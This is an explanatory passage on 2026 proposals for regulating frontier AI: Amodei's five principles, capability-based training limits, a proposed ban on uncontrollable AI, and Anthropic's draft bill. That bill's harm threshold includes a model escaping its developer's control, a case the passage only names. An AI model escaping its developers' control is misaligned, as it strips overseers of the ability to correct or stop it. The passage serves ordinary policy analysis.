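*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that under the last principle, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. These limits therefore apply to capabilities, not compute or loss, and the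 article gives no figures for them. The only number given for the speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Some politicians want a stricter limit. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has proposed a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would face the same measurement problem, because a court would need some way to decide which systems are that powerful.

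The draft federal bill that Anthropic had already shared with members of Congress is more precise about when the government could step in. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause losses above $1 billion, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. This standard is based directly on harm and doesn't require agreement on benchmarks or a model's loss. But Anthropic and OpenAI have made most of their decisions so far because they could no longer rule out danger, and the standard would be hard to meet with that kind of evidence.
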